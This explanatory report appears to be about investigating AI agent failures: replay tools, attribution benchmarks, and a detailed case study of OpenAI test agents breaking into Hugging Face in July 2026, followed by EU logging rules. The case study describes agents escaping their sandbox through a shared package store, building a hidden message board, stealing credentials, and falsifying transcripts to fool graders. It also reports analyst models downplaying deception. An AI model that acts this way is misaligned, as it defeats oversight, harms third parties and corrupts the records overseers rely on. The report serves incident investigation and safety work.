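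Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue against attributing an agent's behaviour to its history without an executed counterfactual or an estimate validated against one. Besides using placebo text, they describe repairing earlier errors, inserting new ones, and changing the apparent source of a passage while keeping its words. In one experiment they cite, the rate at which models corrected a wrong claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether the claim appeared as the model's own thought or as text from elsewhere.

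Editing the context doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent read the guide and saved the outsider's address in its contacts, deleting the guide leaves the address in the contacts. The experiment then measures only the effect of having the guide in the context. To measure the guide's whole effect, the firm has to restart the agent from before it read the guide.

The restored system must also match the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how a check can miss a difference. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed program instead of a model. Restored copies with identical hashes always agreed with each other. But they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current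 position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every difference. Investigators should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run and not only with other copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences change the behaviour of agents that use a model.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) turns this kind of experiment into a tool for finding the step that caused a failure. The tool offers five interventions on a recorded run: resampling an action from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history, or switching to another model from a chosen step onwards. Investigators can use the last three to test for corrupted retrieval, injected instructions and a changed model, respectively.

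The basic operation is to resample an action. The tool keeps everything before the chosen step, has the model generate a new action, and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times. In the Harlow case, the assistant requested the payment in seven of 100 replays from c2. Resampling that decision therefore reduces the chance of the payment by 93 percentage points compared with the recorded run.

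Resampling the earlier decision to read the invoice would also change the result, because every later step, including the decision to pay, would run again. A large effect alone therefore can't identify the responsible step. Shah instead selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero, which he calls the *point of commitment*. Here it is the model call that requested the payment. The assistant's final message to Ortiz comes later, but changing it can't return the money. With few replays, the intervals are wide, and the rule may miss a late step with a modest effect.

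When two errors combine to cause a failure, testing steps one at a time counts the same harm twice. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when the tool redraws it. Redrawing either step alone lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 per cent, so each appears responsible for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total. But redrawing both lowers the rate to 9 per cent, a drop of only 91 points.

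The tool divides the total using the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which an investigator could redraw the steps. Each step accounts for 70 points if redrawn first and 21 points if redrawn second, when the rate falls from 30 to 9 per cent. Each step's share is the average, 45.5 points. Shah's estimates for the two steps were 44 and 45.

These tests show that the method works on small synthetic models with known causes, but Shah has not validated it on real incidents. He also excludes tools with real side effects, so a firm would need to supply simulated ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp consider his method the closest to the standard they propose, but object that it doesn't report how often replays match the original actions or how restored runs compare with live ones. A firm that uses the tool should add both checks. The point of commitment identifies when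 the agent could still have avoided the failure, but the reason for the failure may be in a document the agent read much earlier.

### Can a model find the faulty step?

Replay takes many runs, so developers would like a language model to read the trace and identify the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure this ability. The benchmark contains failed runs of multi-agent systems, and experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best methods at the time identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent.

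*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark, TraceElephant, with complete traces and systems that can be rerun. *CatchBench* (2026) adds another comparison.

| Test | Best step accuracy | Best agent accuracy |
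|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs averaging 9 steps (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Who&When, long runs averaging 29 steps (Zheng and colleagues) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| TraceElephant, complete traces (Chen and colleagues) | 30.3% | 65.9% |
| TraceElephant, with replay (Chen and colleagues) | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| *CatchBench* | 45.2% (GPT-5.5) | Not reported here |

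The newest models tested on *CatchBench*, including GPT-6 Astra, still missed about half of the decisive steps. The scores on long Who&When runs are imprecise because the percentages imply only 28 runs. The true accuracy behind the 39.3 per cent score could be from about 24 to 58 per cent.

Attribution is more accurate when the records are more complete. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the traces, step accuracy fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also judged that outputs alone were insufficient for reliable attribution in at least 21 per cent of the original Who&When cases. Accuracy also depends on the method of analysis. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28 to 31 per cent step accuracy for a structured method on another dataset, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for a model that simply read the trace.

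High scores can be misleading, however. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failures, each created by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). The insertion can leave clues in the wording of the faulty step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-based classifier could identify every faulty step in one part of the benchmark by reading each step separately. General-purpose models that received the whole run found only 56 to 59 per cent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends giving a method credit only if it beats the best of three simple rules, which are to always choose the first step, always the middle step or always the last.

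The labels may also be poor evidence of causes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from successive points in 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each point. If the chance falls from 60 per cent before a step to 10 per cent after it, that step lowered the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Four leading models gave 162 labels for the first mistake in these runs, but only seven marked the step with the largest drop. At about two-thirds of the labelled steps, the chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of the ten labels tested.

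These measurements are approximate because many of the largest drops were estimated from few restarts, and a quarter of the selected runs could not be rebuilt exactly. They also required an average of 331 restarts per failed run. But they suggest that when people and models are asked for the cause of a failure, they often choose a harmless mistake or the step where a problem becomes visible.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. A model reads a failed run in a simulated retailer's back office and replaces one action, and the original agent then continues from that point five times. The model's score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action at the same step. On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with an improvement of 51.3 points, but no two models differed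 by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons.

The subtraction is important because when Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at random steps without correcting anything, it still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. An engineer who corrects a step, restarts the agent and sees it succeed could therefore mistake a lucky rerun for a repair. Even a correction that works may not identify the original cause, because a later action can compensate for an earlier error. For now, the sensible use of these models is to shortlist steps for investigators to test by replay.

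### Tests that need the developer

Context replay can show that a document affected the agent, but not why the model was susceptible to it. To find out why, investigators need the developer's cooperation. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access or special interfaces for serious cases, so that outsiders can examine a model without taking a copy. If the weights are public, anyone can compare versions or examine activations, but the training data usually remains private.

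Investigators can search the training data for examples that resemble the harmful behaviour. An exact search might find the fraudulent account number, while attribution methods can suggest less obvious examples. Finding a suspicious example doesn't prove that it contributed to the behaviour. The strongest test is to train a comparable model without the suspected examples and run both models on the same contexts, but this may be too expensive for a large model.

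Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, takes less work if the developer kept them. Running c2 on each checkpoint can show when the assistant started paying altered invoices. The developer can then examine the data and methods used between the last safe checkpoint and the first unsafe one. Several changes made in that period may have caused the behavior together. After GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suggested that changes to how it used feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial but might have combined to cause the problem. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight versions of the model.

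Activation analysis looks for internal patterns that accompany the behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen 7B, a small model, named the faulty step in 12.7 per cent of short runs, while a probe that read its activations identified it in 47.6 per cent. The activations often contained information about the faulty step that was missing from the model's answer, but this result alone doesn't show whether the model used it.

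*Ablation* tests whether a model uses an internal pattern by removing or suppressing the pattern and running the model again. If the assistant then stops paying forged invoices, the pattern may have contributed to the payments. The developer should also suppress an unrelated pattern of similar size, because damaging any part of a model can change its output. Zheng and colleagues instead strengthened the connection between components that seemed to locate the error and components that wrote the answer, and Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2 per cent.

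Dehghantanha and Homayoun are cautious about weight comparison and activation analysis as well as attribution methods. Results from any of these methods are more convincing when changing the suspected data or component alters the behaviour in the predicted direction.

### Does the model's stated reasoning explain its action?

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Ezell and colleagues list it as useful evidence for all three of their groups of causes. They cite an OpenAI test in which an agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping tests. When Xu and Gao removed the agents' reasoning from one set of traces, three models became 42 to 46 points less accurate at finding the faulty step.

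But finding a mistake in the reasoning is different from finding its cause. In Xu and Gao's traces, the reasoning helped readers locate the errors, but the benchmark's builders had caused them by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt.

An agent's account can also omit the input that matters most. In part of their work, Yun and colleagues sent 54 attacks to agents that had to list the inputs they relied on. Four attacks led to an unauthorised action, and each time the agent's list for that action omitted the input containing the attack. These cases all involved one small model and one task, and the lists were written on request, so they don't show how often longer reasoning is misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite other evidence that written reasoning does not always match the process behind an answer. They also warn that penalising a model for reasoning about misconduct can train it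 to hide the misconduct.

The objection rules out using reasoning as proof of a cause, but not collecting it. A detailed plan that the agent then carries out is good evidence that the action wasn't a random slip. An innocent explanation, or no explanation, is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. A stated reason also gives investigators something to test. If the assistant wrote that it paid because the invoice was overdue, they can change the due date in c2 and sample again. If the payment rate stays the same, the stated reason probably had little effect.

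### Reporting confidence

An incident report should give a separate level of confidence for each finding. For the Harlow payment, the report might contain the following.

| Finding | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent €1,840 to the account ending 4471 | The trace and the bank's record agree | High |
| The account number came from the invoice | It appears in the invoice and nowhere else in the assistant's context | High |
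| This build would request the payment again from the same context | Seven of 100 replays | Estimated rate of 7%, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 13.7% |
| Training data made the assistant more likely to accept altered invoices | The provider has not tested this | Unknown |
| A particular person forged the invoice | No identifying evidence yet | Not established |

The report should name the records and build behind each finding, describe any failed or incomplete tests, and list the causes that investigators couldn't rule out. If the provider later supplies a missing checkpoint or the email company identifies the sender, the firm can revise the affected finding without reopening the others.

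## What the records showed in the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Three parties have since published accounts, each based on different records. Hugging Face used logs of the agents' actions, OpenAI used logs from its own systems, and an outside team used the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning.

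The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran it in containers, isolated computing environments without direct internet access, and switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a shared package store, and they learned to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Many had little chance of passing the test honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board.

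### Two months of warnings

Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory on 12 May, and by 26 May they had used Artifactory to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using this message board around that time and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no response to the discovery.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for points of entry. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and they kept using those rights until Artifactory failed under their heavy traffic late on 4 July.

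An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of Artifactory. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy the next day. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board.

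The agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production server on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory, and this alert finally led OpenAI to the answer. Agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

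On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The credentials alone left some doubt, since a different attacker could have taken the same ones. The host name was stronger evidence because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI.

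### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system in which language models sort security data to find real threats among routine alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it gives no error rate for the analysis.

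Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other firms to choose and check such a model before they need one.

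Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its main figures of about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. A blog post by the company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives the daily totals.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
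| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's computing clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, which the agent had used to run programs. The timeline can therefore start on 9 July, two days before any data left Hugging Face's production servers. The total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so activity elsewhere may be missing.

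OpenAI's records contained the reasoning behind the actions. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it, and its later timeline describes the work of a single "agent". The transcripts showed that hundreds of agents had taken part.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside team came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the team's six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. Both conditions affect how independent the inquiry was.

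They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and the rest included about 63,000 messages. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. To read and sort the material, they used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI supplied free. Safety filters hindered them at first, as they had Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them a version of the model without its cyber filters, and they call access to that version crucial to their work.

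They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

The transcripts also suggested a different motive from the one Hugging Face had inferred from the actions it recovered, which was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent mainly aimed to learn about the software that would grade them, and roughly 30 per cent mainly aimed to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so many of the agents could have passed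 by submitting an answer they had already worked out by a forbidden method.

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the sorting closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Agents with either motive would have searched the same private datasets, so their reasoning is better evidence of motive than their actions. But that reasoning is the agents' own account, and nobody could test it by replay.

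### Checking for missing transcripts

An outside team that depends on a company for its evidence needs a way to tell what the company has left out, deliberately or by accident. Wijk and colleagues had two records of the same events, because each message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They could therefore pick messages at random and look for the matching transcripts.

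The team first ran this test on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the team found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, so the team had been studying a minority of the attack without knowing what the rest looked like.

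For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which included any ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose transcript contained the board's address. The team sampled another 100 messages and searched the combined set of transcripts for their sources. This time they found the exact action that had written the message in 93 cases. In another six they identified the likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript had ended or had lost the relevant part. They couldn't trace the remaining message.

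From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Both estimates are somewhat uncertain because they come from a sample of 100. The Wilson interval is about 95 to nearly 100 per cent for the first (99 out of 100) and 86 to 97 per cent for the second (93 out of 100).

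The test can't detect messages missing from the copy of the board. Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services, though the team believes these channels carried a small minority of the traffic. Someone could have deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had administrator rights over the servers that ran Artifactory. The team saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, though its transcripts stop a week before the copy.

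Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to the fresh copy of Artifactory and the old messages disappeared from the live system. They therefore relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

### Working out when things happened

Investigators need a time for every action to establish which agent discovered something first and which ones copied it. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover when each action happened. Ordinary tracing, which times every span, would have avoided the problem.

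The team instead estimated when each step happened from the transcripts, which sometimes included the current time, for example when an agent asked the computer for the date or received a web response with the time in it. The team used these times as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent's transcript showed 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, step 120 would get a time of 10:10. But if the command at step 101 had taken 20 minutes, the true time would have been about 10:23.

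To measure the error, Wijk and colleagues hid each known time in turn and estimated it from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together, and a hidden time is easier to estimate when its neighbours are close. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The clock readings were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

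The estimated times are accurate enough to reconstruct how the attack grew from hour to hour, but they may not show which of two agents acted first when both acted at nearly the same time. In one case, an agent appeared to have falsified a record before the message board existed. The team suspects that either the estimated time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the agent hadn't falsified anything.

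### Missing and falsified records

Some agents' containers reset during the test, which returned those agents to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of their transcripts. The messages they had sent stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending. The team estimates that resets erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board.

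Other transcripts ended too soon. Many agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. They also didn't establish how those agents would have tried to cheat when submitting their answers.

Falsified records are a more serious problem, because the transcript looks complete. Agents that believed a grader would read their transcripts worked together on ways to show it a false history. Some made transcripts show a command that the computer had not run, or a result that the command had not produced. The team found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. Every case was a small, obvious experiment. In the reasoning that the team saw, agents planned to deceive the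 automatic grader and did not mention deceiving people.

The true number is probably higher, because the AI classifier that searched for falsification missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. A general search for deception during the first visit had missed the problem. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but a successful attempt might leave no evidence. They think such undetected falsification is unlikely because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality too.

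Investigators can still use such transcripts with care. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had to take preparatory steps that remained visible in the record. Investigators can treat entries before those steps as they normally would, but they should confirm each important later action in a record the agent could not influence, such as the logs of the service it contacted.

### Two statements about the same logs

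OpenAI's report also describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. According to the report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". However, Wijk and colleagues read transcripts from OpenAI that contained false results.

OpenAI's point about graders is easy to accept, because it used no grader that read transcripts for this test, so a false entry could not have changed a score in that way. Wijk and colleagues also found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript. Agents often edited log files they could reach, but those were separate copies. If OpenAI means that nobody altered a stored log afterwards, the two reports agree.

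The statement about monitors is harder to reconcile. If a result is false when it is first written to the transcript, the log preserves it accurately, but a monitor that reads the log will still be misled. OpenAI's monitors may use a separate record that the agents couldn't influence, but its report doesn't describe one, and Wijk and colleagues guess that a model assigned to review the agents' conduct would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI may instead have been describing a different group of attempts, since the passage discusses training as well as testing.

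On the published evidence, the two accounts are compatible only if OpenAI's claim is narrower than its wording suggests. OpenAI could resolve this by comparing the 96 transcripts with what its monitors received and with any operating-system records of the commands that actually ran. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they were written.

Neither account gives much assurance about the following week. The team's inquiry stopped at 13 July. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials to change logs, but an investigation of that day would have to check whether they did.

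### Errors by the AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, which were too long for a few people to read in that time, so they left most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers spot-checked as much of it as they could, but the agents' reports were long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

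Some of the mistakes were basic. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier found ten cases in which agents had considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and only three to six of them were genuine. Another classifier was so poor at distinguishing plans to falsify transcripts from plans to deceive the grader directly that the team merged the two categories.

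The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, which the team asked to review it, also played down what happened. It suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

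Using GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret the evidence also created a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack and was one of the models under investigation. The team noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the inquiry could not have been done in the time available without AI. Their main findings are more trustworthy than their individual anecdotes. The counts of agents and messages can be checked against the board, but the interpretation of a single exchange often depended on one analyst's reading. Hugging Face's grouping of 17,600 actions probably carries a similar risk.

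### The main model was out of reach

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The precaution was sensible because the model had just broken into another company, but it prevented the most useful experiments.

With access, the team could have restarted agents from their discovery of the message board and changed one fact at a time. For example, the team could have told some agents that nobody would read their transcripts and measured how many still joined the attack. That would have tested whether the mistaken belief about the grader caused much of the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it powered only about one in 20 of the agents involved, so replays with it would mainly have shown how a different build behaved.

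OpenAI ran a related experiment with a model it did not name. When the model attempted ExploitGym tasks with the harness and system prompt from one of OpenAI's products, its tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of the original level. This preliminary result suggests that the harness and system prompt made a large difference, but OpenAI changed both at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. OpenAI kept the research model's weights in restricted storage, so a supervised replay is still possible if the company allows it.

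### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of model reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess it.

The dates make it plausible that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning could have detected their activity before they first obtained data from a Hugging Face production server, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They had reached the internet about 76 hours earlier and set up the new message board about 60 hours earlier. They had also been running commands for about 44 hours in a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Many of the agents discussed such activity openly in their reasoning, and the team found no sign that they had tried to disguise that reasoning.

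But OpenAI improved its search methods with knowledge of this incident, so detecting it is a weak test. The company doesn't say which action would have triggered the alert, or how many false alerts the same settings would have produced among the tens of thousands of agents in these tests. For a convincing test, OpenAI would run the monitor on several weeks of past research activity, including incidents its developers had not seen, and publish all the alerts.

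An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI's staff received one warning two weeks before the breach and another six days before, both of which gave them far more time than the new system would have. They let the test continue after the first and resumed cyber testing within two days of the second. The harder problem was recognising that agents had begun to cooperate against the company's controls, and making sure that the people who could stop them knew.

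Some of the changes that OpenAI announced in August address this. It had mainly monitored the reasoning of models that its staff used for coding. It now also monitors reasoning during the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively dismiss one of these serious alerts within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had a strong reason to stop the test.

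OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests of a given type across the company, and another that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It is adding sensors to the machines that host the agents and writing rules about which kinds of misconduct staff must report and to whom. The sensors may be especially useful to investigators because they could record what ran on a machine even when an agent has falsified its transcript.

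### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days, over a weekend, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible. Two other incidents in 2026 took longer to come to light. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models dating to April. In August, OpenAI learned of an agent incident on 18 June involving access to an Australian Medicare portal.

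| Incident | Began | Came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | 11 July | Shut the agents out on 13 July | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face, as OpenAI's responsibility | 11 July | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 44 to 74 days |
| Anthropic's breaches | April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | 91 to 120 days |

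The figures in the last column measure slightly different things. Anthropic's is the time from the earliest breach to public disclosure, so its staff may have discovered the problem sooner. OpenAI's nine days would be much longer if counted from May, when an internal team first saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet.

Three incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, but they show how far back an investigator may need to look. OpenAI identified its part in the Hugging Face attack while most of the transcripts and messages still existed. A company that kept its agents' records for only 30 days would have lost those from 18 June before August.

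## Retention, privacy and access to the records

The EU's AI Act requires a business that uses a *high-risk* AI system to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, longer than the delay in any of the 2026 incidents. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and decisions about access to essential services. An assistant that pays a firm's invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the firm in the Harlow case would largely decide for itself how long to keep its traces.

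### What the EU requires companies to log

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system has become risky or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

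For other systems, Article 12 lists purposes but no fields, and doesn't mention prompts, model versions or tool calls. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logging all of these isn't enough when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective human oversight, which system logs rarely cover. The approval and delegation records in the Harlow case would cover some of them.

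Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. The EU's own standards are also late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives this delay as one reason for the Act's postponement. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

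Article 19 covers storage by providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers storage by deployers. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires. Neither article entitles a deployer to see the provider's logs, so a deployer that wants them needs a contract that grants access.

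### Who reports an incident, and when

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

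The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but before it tells the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A firm that restores a server from backup in the first hour could lose evidence and breach this rule.

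The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the logging rules. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The Omnibus also narrowed this second group, because AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

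Article 73 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers little yet because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Another provision exempts systems that reach the market before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Under a literal reading, a company that launched a hiring tool in October 2026 would have no duty to report an incident involving it in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, had not published the final version by summer 2026.

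The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it regards as posing systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists their reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They keep the related documents for at least five years.

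California and New York regulate developers of frontier models, which are the models trained with the most computing power. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
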